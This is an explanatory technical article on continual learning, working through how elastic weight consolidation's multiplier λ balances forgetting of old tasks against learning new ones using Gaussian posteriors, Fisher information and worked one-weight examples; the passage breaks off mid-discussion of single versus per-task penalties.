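# How a precision multiplier trades forgetting against new learning in models trained task by task with Gaussian posteriors

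## Learning tasks in sequence with a Gaussian over the weights

Continual learning studies models that learn a series of tasks one after another, usually without access to the data from earlier tasks. This is hard for neural networks because a network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, its weights, and training on a new task changes them. One family of methods limits the damage by storing, alongside the trained weights, an estimate of how far each weight can move before performance on the old tasks suffers. The estimate is a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with one dimension for each weight. A multiplier, λ, sets how tightly the Gaussian constrains the weights during later training, and so how much old skill the model gives up in exchange for new.

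### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in a small network that had thoroughly learned 17 sums, 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, called the network's forgetting "anything but gradual", whereas people who memorise one list of word pairs and then a competing list forget the first list fairly gradually.

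Much larger models also forget earlier tasks. Ludwig (2026), in *DRAP*, trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with seven billion weights, on three suites of manipulation tasks in turn. Its success rate on the first suite was 77% after training on that suite, 11% after training on the second, and zero after training on the third. The model still learned the later suites, reaching 83% on the second and 71% on the third right after training on each.

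Language models forget too, though how much depends heavily on how they are trained. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model 1,000 trivia facts by updating all its weights, and its score on a separate question-answering benchmark fell by 89%. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a language model to use software tools and found two settings whose tool-use scores differed by about one percentage point, while their scores on older abilities differed by about nine. The setting with the lower learning rate and smaller batches retained more of the older abilities. The methods described here depend on the fact that two sets of weights can perform almost equally well on a new task but very differently on old ones.

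Stability is keeping performance on old tasks; plasticity is the ability to learn the new one. To measure them, write a_k,j for the accuracy on task j once the model has trained on tasks 1 to k. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure a failure of stability as the drop from the best earlier accuracy:

forgetting of task j = (highest a_l,j over earlier stages l < k) − a_k,j

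For the robot model's first suite, this gives 0.77 − 0.00 = 0.77. Using the highest accuracy matters when later training first helps an old task and then hurts it. In an example from the same paper, accuracy on the first of four tasks is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each successive task. Forgetting is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, whereas backward transfer, an alternative measure that starts from the accuracy right after the task was learned, gives a loss of only 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

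A failure of plasticity shows up as a shortfall on the new task. Train a fresh model on task k alone, call its accuracy ã_k, and subtract what the sequential learner managed:

shortfall on task k = ã_k − a_k,k

*A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the same comparison, with the sign reversed and averaged over tasks, as forward transfer. Chaudhry and colleagues instead compare against a model trained on the data of all the tasks together, and call the shortfall intransigence. Some papers report only accuracy on the current task. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) found that many methods reach the accuracy ceiling on the common image benchmarks, so this measure can make it look as if they give up no plasticity. For language models, losses can replace accuracies. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic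 Forgetting* (2026) measures plasticity by the loss on the fine-tuning data and stability by how well the original pretraining loss is preserved.

### Bayes' rule, one task at a time

On paper, Bayes' rule handles a sequence of tasks with no forgetting at all. It treats the weights θ as unknown quantities and describes the current knowledge about them by a probability distribution. Before any training that distribution is the prior, p(θ). Once data D_A from task A arrive, the rule turns the prior into a posterior:

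p(θ | D_A) ∝ p(D_A | θ) p(θ)

Here p(D_A | θ), the likelihood, is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the data, and ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". Now task B arrives. If its data are independent of task A's once the weights are fixed, the two likelihoods multiply, so

p(θ | D_A, D_B) ∝ p(D_B | θ) p(D_A | θ) p(θ) ∝ p(D_B | θ) p(θ | D_A)

The posterior after task A serves as the prior for the next task. Task A's data affect the final distribution only through this posterior, so the learner can discard them. Training on the tasks in the opposite order would give the same final distribution.

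For example, suppose someone estimates a length from equally noisy measurements, starting from a flat prior. The first ten measurements average 2, so the Gaussian posterior is centred on 2. The next thirty average 4. Using the first posterior as the prior for these thirty gives a new posterior centred on (10 × 2 + 30 × 4) / 40 = 3.5, the same centre as using all forty measurements at once.

In that example the posterior stays Gaussian at every stage, and two numbers describe it completely. The posterior of a neural network has no compact form, because the likelihood depends on the weights through many layers of nonlinear functions, and computing its normalizing constant requires integrating over millions of dimensions. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) surveys the approximations researchers use instead. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic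 Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) breaks the procedure into two steps. The learner first uses its approximate posterior as the prior for the new data, then fits a new Gaussian to the resulting posterior.

### The Laplace approximation

The usual way to fit that Gaussian is the Laplace approximation, which David MacKay brought to neural networks in 1992. It uses only the trained weights and the curvature of the loss around them.

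Take a model with a single weight, and let E(θ) = −log p(θ | D_A). Apart from a constant, E is the training loss summed over task A's examples, plus a term from the prior. (With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, that term is ordinary L2 regularisation.) Training finds a minimum of E at some value θ_old. A second-order Taylor expansion around it reads

E(θ) ≈ E(θ_old) + E′(θ_old)(θ − θ_old) + ½ E″(θ_old)(θ − θ_old)²

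At a minimum the slope E′ is zero, so the middle term drops out. Write h for the second derivative E″(θ_old) and undo the logarithm:

p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant × exp(−½ h (θ − θ_old)²)

A Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² has a density proportional to exp(−(θ − μ)² / 2σ²). The two expressions match if μ = θ_old and 1/σ² = h.

So the curvature h of the loss is the precision of the Gaussian, 1/σ². The width σ is therefore 1/√h, so four times the curvature means half the width. Suppose one weight has h = 100 and another has h = 1. Their Gaussians have widths 0.1 and 1. Moving the first weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss E by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.005. High curvature, high precision and a narrow Gaussian all mean that task A's data constrain the weight tightly.

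With many weights, the trained values form a vector μ and the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, which becomes the precision matrix Λ:

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant + ½ (θ − μ)ᵀ Λ (θ − μ)

Each diagonal entry of Λ is the curvature along one weight. The off-diagonal entries give how shifting one weight changes the penalty for shifting another. To learn task B, the model minimises task B's loss plus the quadratic term on the right, which penalises distance from the previous mean μ. The online Laplace approximation then adds task B's curvature to Λ before the next task.

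All of this depends on a parabola fitted at θ_old. Far from that point, the true loss may rise faster or slower than the parabola, and the Gaussian cannot represent the difference.

### The Fisher information in place of the Hessian

Using the Hessian directly is difficult for two reasons. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Also, training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, so some of the computed curvatures can be negative. A Gaussian cannot have a negative precision, and a penalty with negative precision would push a weight away from its old value.

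Most methods therefore substitute the Fisher information. Its diagonal entry for weight i, in the notation of van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, slightly simplified, is

F_i = E_x E_y [ (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)² ], evaluated at θ = θ_old

F_i is the average squared derivative of a label's log-probability with respect to weight i. The outer average is over inputs x from the old task, and the inner average is over labels y drawn from the trained model's predictions for each input.

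It is not obvious that squared first derivatives should have anything to do with second derivatives. The link is a short calculation. For any one label,

−∂² log p = (∂ log p)² − (∂²p) / p

When we average over labels drawn from the model, the last term becomes the sum of ∂²p over all labels, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The average squared gradient therefore equals the average curvature of the loss under the model's own labels. This is close to the curvature of the actual loss if the model's predictions match the real labels well, as they should near a good minimum. For a logistic model with one weight that predicts "yes" with probability p for an input x, this average squared gradient and the curvature of the actual loss both equal p(1 − p)x².

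The substitute also takes little compute, because it needs only first derivatives, which training already computes. It is never negative, because it is an average of squares, and the full matrix is positive semi-definite for the same reason. F_i is an average over examples, so the precision given by Bayes' rule is F_i times the number of examples.

Chaudhry and colleagues offer a second interpretation of the Fisher information, F, that doesn't involve the posterior. For a small change in the weights, half the squared change weighted by F approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Under this interpretation, the penalty discourages changes in what the model predicts on old inputs.

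Many programs that compute a "Fisher" use the observed labels, which gives the empirical Fisher rather than this quantity. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) warns that the variants are not interchangeable.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, combined these pieces into elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, and the method usually carries the date 2017, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it. EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher information and trains on the new task by minimising

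L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

where L_new is the new task's loss and the sum runs over all the weights.

The name comes from picturing each weight as attached to a spring anchored at its old value, with stiffness λF_i. Training on the new task starts from the old weights, so the springs exert no force at first, and each spring's pull grows in proportion to the distance its weight moves. The team took the idea partly from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses enlarge and stay enlarged through later learning, and if experimenters erase the enlargements, the mouse loses the skill. The team also reasoned that because a large network can solve a task with many different weight settings, one that solves the new task probably lies close to the old weights.

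The Bayesian argument yields a penalty with no free constant, which amounts to λ = 1 when losses and curvatures are sums over the data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added λ to the final objective and explained in half a sentence that it sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. They chose its value by search, settling on 400 for a sequence of Atari games, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how the program scales the loss and the Fisher information. λ can also absorb terms left over from the derivation. *Rethinking Quantum Continual Learning with Quantum Fisher Information* (2026) explains, for example, that EWC either drops the curvature of the original prior or absorbs it into the regularisation strength.

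Their first test used handwritten digits, with a different fixed shuffling of the pixels for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task once the second began. An isotropic penalty, which constrains every weight equally, preserved much of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. EWC preserved the first task and learned the second. The comparison with the isotropic penalty shows that the individual F_i, and not merely the presence of a penalty, allowed the network to learn the new task.

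Later results vary with the difficulty of the problem. Van de Ven split a dataset of digits and one of small colour photographs into five tasks each. With λ tuned, EWC raised final accuracy across all the tasks from 85.4% to 99.1% on the digits and from 69.5% to 84.9% on the photographs. On Ludwig's robot suites, with training confined to a selected part of the network, EWC slowed forgetting but did not prevent it. Success on the first suite fell from 76% to 41% after training on the second and to 3% after the third.

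At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes and EWC reduces to ordinary training that starts from the old weights. This discards the stored posterior, and catastrophic forgetting returns in full. As λ grows very large, every weight with a non-zero F_i stays fixed at its old value. The model keeps its old performance but can learn the new task only through weights that are irrelevant to the old one according to the Fisher information, and there may be too few of those to learn it well.

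## How the multiplier moves the solution, and why a narrow posterior resists change

When λ is between zero and infinity, the model settles somewhere between its old weights and the best weights for the new task. If the model has a single weight and each task's loss is a parabola, simple algebra gives the exact point where it settles and how much worse it does on each task than it would with that task's best weight.

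### One weight and two parabolas

Measure the weight θ from the previous mean, so that the old task's best value is 0. Let d be the new task's best value, and count each loss from its own minimum:

old loss = ½ a θ²

new loss = ½ h (θ − d)²

Here a is the curvature of the old loss and h the curvature of the new one. Because the old loss is exactly a parabola, the Laplace approximation makes no error, and the stored Gaussian has mean 0 and precision a. Training on the new task with multiplier λ then minimises

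½ h (θ − d)² + ½ λ a θ²

The slope of this sum is h(θ − d) + λaθ, which is zero at

θ = d × h / (λa + h)

The weight therefore moves a share h/(λa + h) of the distance to the new optimum, ending at an average of the old and new optima weighted by λa and h respectively. In the earlier example of measuring a length, a and h are in the ratio 10 to 30. With λ = 1, the estimate moves three quarters of the way from 2 to 4. Setting λ = 3 would count the ten old measurements as thirty, and the estimate would stop halfway, at 3.

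Substituting the solution into the two losses gives what each task loses, now measured in loss instead of accuracy:

forgetting = ½ a (hd / (λa + h))²

new-task shortfall = ½ h (λad / (λa + h))²

If a = 4, h = 1 and d = 1, the old task constrains the weight four times as tightly as the new one.

| λ | Width of the Gaussian, 1/√(λa) | Share of the distance moved | Forgetting | New-task shortfall | Sum |
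|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.714 | 1.020 | 0.041 | 1.061 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.476 | 0.477 |
| very large | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0.500 | near 0.500 |

A narrow posterior resists change because the same distance spans more of its widths. The new optimum is always at distance 1 from the previous mean. At λ = 0.1, that is about 0.6 widths, well within the Gaussian's typical range. At λ = 10, it is more than six widths, and the new data would have to be far stronger to pull the weight there.

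### Why the sum is smallest at λ = 1

At λ = 1 the training objective is ½h(θ − d)² + ½aθ², which is the new loss (the shortfall) plus the old loss (the forgetting). Training therefore minimises the sum in the last column. This sum is a parabola in θ with a single minimum at θ₁, and any other λ leads to a different θ and so a larger sum. Ending at θ instead of θ₁ increases the sum by ½(a + h)(θ − θ₁)².

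The smallest possible sum is ½d² × ah/(a + h), which is 0.4 in the example. No training method can reduce it, because one weight cannot equal 0 and 1 at once. A model trained on both tasks' data together would have the same sum. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2023) proves a related identity for two linear regression tasks and an isotropic penalty, in which forgetting and failure to learn add up to the excess error over both tasks. Those two tasks share an optimum, so none of the error is unavoidable in this sense, and it comes instead from noisy and limited data.

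Setting λ ten times too low raises the sum much more than setting it ten times too high. In the table, λ = 0.1 adds 0.661 to the best possible sum, while λ = 10 adds only 0.077. This difference depends on the choice of a = 4 and h = 1. Swapping the two curvatures also swaps the increases, which makes the larger λ the worse error. It is safer to err towards a strong penalty when the old task constrains a weight more tightly than the new one does.

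λ also has a meaning as an exchange rate. At the solution the two pulls balance, h(d − θ) = λaθ. The left side is the rate at which the new loss falls as the weight moves further, and aθ is the rate at which the old loss rises. Training stops where one more small unit of forgetting would buy exactly λ units of improvement on the new task. Someone who cares ten times as much about the old task as about the new one can sensibly choose λ = 10, even though the plain sum of losses then comes out higher.

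This assumes that the stored precision is right. If it is c × a instead of a, then λ = 1/c restores the correct penalty, so for a single weight the multiplier can fix any error in the precision. Ritter and colleagues therefore use the best λ to check the Gaussian approximation. A value far from 1 indicates that the approximation over- or underestimates the uncertainty about the weights.

### How training reaches the balance point

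The formula describes where training ends. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked at the steps on the way. With learning rate η, they rearranged one step of gradient descent on the penalised loss as

new θ = (1 − ηλa) θ + ηλa θ_old − η × (slope of the new task's loss)

Each step moves the weight along the new task's gradient and also pulls it back a fraction ηλa of the way to its old value. This pull multiplies the contribution of every past gradient by (1 − ηλa) at each step, so important weights behave as though they had a smaller learning rate.

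For the two parabolas, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the balance point by 1 − η(λa + h). With a = 4, h = 1 and η = 0.01, the first step moves the weight by 0.01 whatever λ is, because the penalty has zero gradient at the previous mean. Each step closes 5% of the remaining gap to 0.2 when λ = 1, and 41% of the remaining gap to 0.024 when λ = 10, so the stronger penalty stops the weight sooner and closer to the previous mean.

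A large λ can also make training break down. If ηλa exceeds 1, the pull carries the weight past its old value. In the parabola model, each overshoot is larger than the last once η(λa + h) exceeds 2, so with a = 100 and λ = 10, the learning rate has to stay below about 0.002. Lubana and colleagues trained a network of 1.2 million weights on ten tasks of small colour photographs and found that EWC became unstable when just five weights had a product ηλF above 1. Capping the product at 1 for those weights prevented the instability. The stiffest few weights limit how large λ can be at a given learning rate. In an experiment that split a dataset of digits into two tasks, Ritter and colleagues lowered the starting learning rate for the second task according to λ to keep training from diverging.

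### Many directions at once

With many weights, the contours of a quadratic loss are ellipsoids, whose axes are the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix. The loss rises steeply along the short axes and slowly along the long ones, and the curvature along each axis is the corresponding eigenvalue. If A is the old task's curvature matrix, H the new task's and **d** the vector from the old optimum to the new one, the solution is

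**θ** = (λA + H)⁻¹ H **d**

The proof that λ = 1 gives the smallest sum also applies here without changes, because the objective is still the old loss plus the new one.

We assume that A and H have the same axes, so the problem splits into separate one-weight problems, each with its own a, h and d. Without this assumption, moving along one axis of the old loss also changes the pull along others. Li and colleagues also assume this in their regression analysis, as the condition that the two tasks' data covariance matrices commute, and leave the general case open.

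Set h = d = 1 in every direction and vary only the old curvature a.

| Old curvature a | Share moved, λ = 1 | Forgetting, λ = 1 | Shortfall, λ = 1 | Share moved, λ = 10 | Forgetting, λ = 10 | Shortfall, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.490 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.091 | 0.004 | 0.413 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.500 | 0.013 | 0.125 |
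| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.909 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

At λ = 1, the very stiff direction (a = 100) and the very flat one (a = 0.01) produce the same small amount of forgetting, about 0.005. The weight hardly moves in the stiff direction, and although it moves almost the whole way in the flat one, the old loss barely rises. Most of the forgetting comes from directions in between, where the weight matters somewhat to the old task, but not enough to keep it from moving.

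Calculus locates the worst case. As a function of a, the forgetting is ½h²d² × a/(λa + h)², and its derivative has the sign of h − λa. Forgetting therefore rises with a up to

a = h/λ

and falls after that. At the peak the weight stops exactly halfway, and the forgetting there is hd²/(8λ). So h/λ works as a soft threshold: the new task largely gets its way in directions flatter than this, and the old task in directions stiffer than this.

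Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.1. Peak forgetting falls tenfold, from 0.125 to 0.0125, and the conflict moves into flatter directions. In the stiffest direction the shortfall barely changes, because the old task had already fixed the weight there. But it grows from 0.125 to 0.413 where a = 1, and from 0.004 to 0.125 where a = 0.1. The new task could use those directions at λ = 1. A larger multiplier protects the old task by restricting the new task's use of them, and each further increase restricts directions that matter less to the old task.

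An appendix figure by Ritter and colleagues shows the effect in two dimensions, with contours of a Gaussian likelihood for the new task and of a Gaussian prior at several values of λ. The joint maximum shifts towards the new task's optimum when λ is below 1 and towards the previous mean when λ is above 1. The direction-by-direction formula implies that the path between these two points is generally curved. For example, with old curvatures of 100 and 0.01 along the two axes, and h = d = 1, the joint maximum is at (1, 1) when λ = 0. At λ = 0.1 it is at about (0.09, 1.00), having moved almost entirely along the stiff axis. It doesn't get halfway back along the flat axis until λ = 100.

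The same example explains why the isotropic penalty did so poorly in the first EWC experiment. To keep the stiff coordinate at 0.01, an isotropic penalty needs a precision of 99 in both directions. This also holds the flat coordinate at 0.01, which adds 0.49 to the new task's loss to prevent a change that would have added 0.005 to the old task's loss. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses the same difference between stiff and flat weights to fine-tune a language model through small added matrices. Its penalty holds the high-curvature weights in these matrices and lets the low-curvature ones move.

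### How much flat space a network has

How much the exact value of λ matters depends on how a real network's curvatures are distributed. Ritter and colleagues point out that the posterior becomes more peaked as data accumulate, which leaves the weights less room to change on later tasks. They still expected the weights to remain flexible enough, because the Hessians of neural networks are flat in most directions.

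Their source is *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017), which found that the eigenvalues form a large bulk near zero and a few outliers far from it. When the researchers enlarged the network and kept the data fixed, only the bulk scaled. When they kept the network's size fixed and changed the data, for instance by making the classes harder to separate, only the outliers changed. This suggests that a larger network adds mainly flat directions, and that more demanding old data mainly affect the stiff ones. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes the pattern as persistent and traces it to nearby configurations with so much symmetry that many curvatures are exactly zero. Breaking the symmetry spreads the eigenvalues into the clusters and outliers that researchers observe.

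Flat directions help only if moving along them reduces the new task's loss. If the new optimum differs from the old one only along a stiff axis, the number of flat axes makes no difference. Forgetting can also add up across many flat directions. In the example above, one direction with a = 0.01 adds 0.005 to forgetting at λ = 1, but a thousand of them add 4.9, as much as 39 directions at the peak.

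Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found isolated outlier eigenvalues in a model with 160 million weights, evaluated on the kind of text it was trained on. They found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, evaluated on Wikipedia text. The loss falls as the weights move along the directions with negative eigenvalues, so the model is not at a minimum for that text and a bowl-shaped penalty describes the loss wrongly. They call the result for OpenAI's model only indicative, because they do not know what data it was trained on.

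Granziol and Juarev also tested how strongly the curvature couples different layers. They multiplied the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter model by random vectors, with and without the cross-layer terms. Dropping those terms changed the product by about 94% of its size on average. A stiff direction in such a model combines weights from many layers, so how far a single weight moves depends on how the others move.

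### A peaked posterior and a sharp loss

In the Laplace approximation, the precision of the posterior equals the curvature of the loss, which leads to an apparent contradiction. A narrow posterior reduces forgetting, as the row for a = 100 shows. But a sharp loss makes forgetting worse, because the old loss rises by ½ad² if the weight moves the full distance d.

The way out is to give the two roles separate symbols. Let p be the precision stored in the Gaussian and keep a for the true curvature of the old loss. Then

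forgetting = ½ a (hd / (λp + h))²

The curvature a of the old loss determines how much a given movement of the weight increases that loss, and the stored precision p determines how far the weight moves. Forgetting therefore rises with a and falls with p. The multiplier λ acts only on p, so it can limit the movement but can't flatten the old loss.

In the next three cases, h = d = 1 again and the old loss is sharp, with a = 100. Without a penalty, the weight moves all the way and the old loss rises by 50. With λ = 1 and the correct precision, p = 100, the old loss rises by 0.005. If the Gaussian has the wrong precision, p = 1, the weight moves halfway and the old loss rises by 12.5.

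When p = a, raising a reduces movement but increases the damage per unit of movement. Once a exceeds h/λ, the first effect is larger, so forgetting falls as a rises. Without a penalty, the threshold h/λ is infinite, so a sharper loss always means more forgetting.

The model can do well on both tasks if the old loss is flat. A sharp old loss still causes some loss in performance under the penalty, but mostly on the new task, because the narrow posterior protects the old task by limiting how much the model learns of the new one. The smallest possible sum of forgetting and shortfall, ½d² × ah/(a + h), always grows with a. For h = d = 1, it is 0.005 at a = 0.01, 0.25 at a = 1 and 0.495 at a = 100.

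### Do flat minima forget less?

If sharpness makes a given movement more damaging, training the old task to a flatter minimum should reduce forgetting even without a penalty. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, proposed this and derived a bound from the same Taylor expansion that underlies the Laplace approximation. Write Δ for the change in the weights and a_max for the largest curvature of the old loss. Then

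forgetting ≈ ½ ΔᵀAΔ ≤ ½ a_max ‖Δ‖²

This is the sharp-loss effect, because no stored Gaussian is involved. The bound is exact only if the weights move along the sharpest axis. In a high-dimensional space, a random movement is nearly perpendicular to any one axis. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore noted that the whole spectrum of eigenvalues matters, and that forgetting is more likely to be low when more eigenvalues are near zero.

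To find flatter minima they used a "stable" training regime with dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), small batches, and a high initial learning rate that decays from task to task. The "plastic" regime did without these. On two tasks made from digits with shuffled pixels, they varied the regime separately for each task:

| Regime on the old task | Regime on the new task | Forgetting |
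|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.61 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 |

Changing only the old task's regime cuts forgetting from 19.37 to 4.77, a larger gain than changing only the new task's regime. This fits the idea that the shape of the old minimum matters most, but it does not isolate the effect of curvature. The team's measurements showed that the stable regime also kept the weights closer to their earlier values, so it reduced ‖Δ‖ as well as a_max. Part of the apparent benefit of flatness therefore comes from less movement, which a penalty also produces.

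Over twenty tasks of shuffled digits, the stable regime reached an average accuracy of 80.1%, against 70.7% for EWC and 44.4% for plain training. On twenty tasks of colour photographs, it reached 59.9%, against 42.7% for EWC and 40.4% for plain training. Mirzadeh and colleagues left it to later work to combine their regime with methods such as EWC.

The bound is uninformative when the weights move so far that the parabola no longer describes the loss. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) examines networks scaled so that their weights do move far, and still finds a clear correlation between sharpness and forgetting. This correlation supports the idea behind the bound, but it doesn't show that the quadratic formula explains the forgetting. *PLATE* (2026) applies the formula to training that can change the weights only within a chosen set of directions. The relevant a_max is then the largest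 curvature within that set, so excluding the stiff directions lowers the worst-case forgetting. This amounts to a hard version of the threshold h/λ, in which stiff directions stay fixed and the others move without a penalty.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* comes closer to separating curvature from movement in language models. It pretrained small models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which at each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. After a 60-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on computer code, its pretraining loss had risen by about 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 with the standard optimiser. The models were compared at equal loss on the new data, so the difference in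 forgetting can't be explained by the SAM models learning less.

The team also measured curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights, and found it lower in the SAM models. They credit the gain to this flatter loss, not to smaller steps. Their cleanest evidence comes from a test with no new task. They added random noise to the weights, scaled to the size of each layer's weights, and the SAM models again degraded less. Because the team set the relative size of the movement, a tendency to move less cannot explain the difference.

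The quadratic formula itself was reasonably accurate. It usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning and was most accurate at small fine-tuning learning rates. When the parameters moved far, the true loss rose more slowly than the parabola, so a penalty built from that parabola would be too large at λ = 1.

On a larger model, with one billion parameters, a SAM phase reduced forgetting by 31% after later training on one set of mathematics problems and by 35% after instruction training, but brought no improvement after training on music data. Longer pretraining has the opposite effect to SAM. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extended pretraining makes weights progressively more fragile under later updates, and in the SAM experiments, curvature along the fine-tuning direction grew with the amount of pretraining.

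The SAM team tested the combination that Mirzadeh and colleagues had left open. They fine-tuned SAM-pretrained and ordinary models with EWC, tuning λ separately for each, and the same value worked best for both. The SAM models still gave better trade-offs between old and new loss, on both code and music. The two-parabola model predicts this kind of advantage, because a smaller value of a lowers the best achievable sum even when the penalty is exactly right.

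## Where the multiplier enters the calculation

With one old task and one new one, λ can multiply the penalty, the stored precision or the old task's curvature. Training reaches the same weights whichever it multiplies, except that the choice may affect whether λ also scales the prior from before the first task. From the third task on, the learner needs a Gaussian that covers several earlier tasks, and the result depends on whether the stored Gaussian already includes λ.

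### Carrying the multiplier forward

Number the tasks 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write H_t for the curvature of task t's loss, and μ_t and Λ_t for the mean and precision stored after task t. Λ_0 is the precision of the initial prior. Suppose λ multiplies the whole penalty, as in the EWC formula. Training on task 2 then minimises

L_2(θ) + ½ λ (θ − μ_1)ᵀ Λ_1 (θ − μ_1)

The Laplace approximation takes the curvature of this whole objective at its minimum. Task 2's loss contributes H_2. The penalty is a parabola with the same curvature everywhere, and it contributes λΛ_1. The precision to store is therefore H_2 + λΛ_1, and in general

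Λ_new = H_new + λΛ_old

Training on task 3 multiplies this precision by λ again, so task 1's curvature enters the task 3 penalty with a factor of λ², and each further task adds another factor of λ.

Ritter and colleagues avoid this by applying λ to each task's curvature once, when it joins the running total:

Λ_new = λH_new + Λ_old

The penalty then uses Λ_new as it stands. The initial prior never receives a multiplier. The two rules give these penalties for λ = 3, if training on task 1 uses the prior unscaled:

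| Task in training | λ on the whole penalty, carried forward | λ on each task's curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3H_1 + 3Λ_0 | 3H_1 + Λ_0 |
| 3 | 3H_2 + 9H_1 + 9Λ_0 | 3H_2 + 3H_1 + Λ_0 |
| 4 | 3H_3 + 9H_2 + 27H_1 + 27Λ_0 | 3H_3 + 3H_2 + 3H_1 + Λ_0 |
| 5 | 3H_4 + 9H_3 + 27H_2 + 81H_1 + 81Λ_0 | 3H_4 + 3H_3 + 3H_2 + 3H_1 + Λ_0 |

After four tasks, the first rule weights task 1's curvature 27 times as heavily as task 4's, although nothing in the data makes task 1 more important. It also makes the whole penalty much stronger. If every task has curvature 1 and the initial prior is flat, training on the fifth task moves the weight 1/121 of the way to that task's optimum under the first rule and 1/13 under the second, compared with 1/5 when λ = 1.

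A λ below 1 favours recent tasks instead. At λ = 0.5, the first rule gives task 1 an eighth of task 4's weight. Some discounting of old tasks can be useful, and online EWC has a separate decay factor, γ, for it. But when one number controls both the penalty's strength and the discount, strengthening the penalty also shifts weight towards the oldest tasks.

A program can also store the unscaled sum of the curvatures and multiply it by λ only when computing the penalty. It never stores the product, so powers of λ don't build up. For task 5, the penalty uses the precision λ(H_1 + H_2 + H_3 + H_4 + Λ_0), which matches Ritter and colleagues' rule except that λ also scales the initial prior's precision, Λ_0.

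Equal weights on the curvatures do not make the tasks equal in every respect, because the mean has a history of its own. Take one weight, a flat initial prior and four tasks of curvature 1 with best values d_1 to d_4. With λ = 3, the means after task 4 are

carried forward: 0.675 d_1 + 0.225 d_2 + 0.075 d_3 + 0.025 d_4

on each curvature: 0.579 d_1 + 0.193 d_2 + 0.129 d_3 + 0.100 d_4

At λ = 1, both rules give each task a quarter of the influence on the mean. At λ = 3, the second rule still favours task 1, because each new task counts once during its own training while the old tasks each count three times. After training, the rule triples the new task's curvature but leaves the mean unchanged. Task 1 ends with about six times as much influence on the mean as task 4, compared with 27 times under the first rule.

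### One penalty per task, or one running penalty

The original EWC paper also left open whether to use one penalty or several. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote, the method could keep the weights close to those learned for both earlier tasks with either two separate penalties or one, since the sum of two quadratic penalties is also a quadratic penalty. For their Atari experiments, they described adding a penalty for each task, anchored at the weights the network had when the penalty was added.

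Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objected that using a separate penalty for each earlier task counts early tasks twice. While the network learned task B, a penalty pulled it towards the weights for task A, so the weights after B already reflect A's data. A penalty centred on those weights protects both tasks, and adding the old penalty around A's weights counts A's data again.

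In the case of one weight, let A and B both have curvature 1, with best values 0 and 1, and let λ = 1. Training on B with A's penalty ends at ½. The true combined loss of the two tasks is

½θ² + ½(θ − 1)² = (θ − ½)² + constant

A single running penalty has precision 1 + 1 = 2 and is centred on ½, so it reproduces this loss exactly. The two separate penalties give

½θ² + ½(θ − ½)² = (θ − ¼)² + constant

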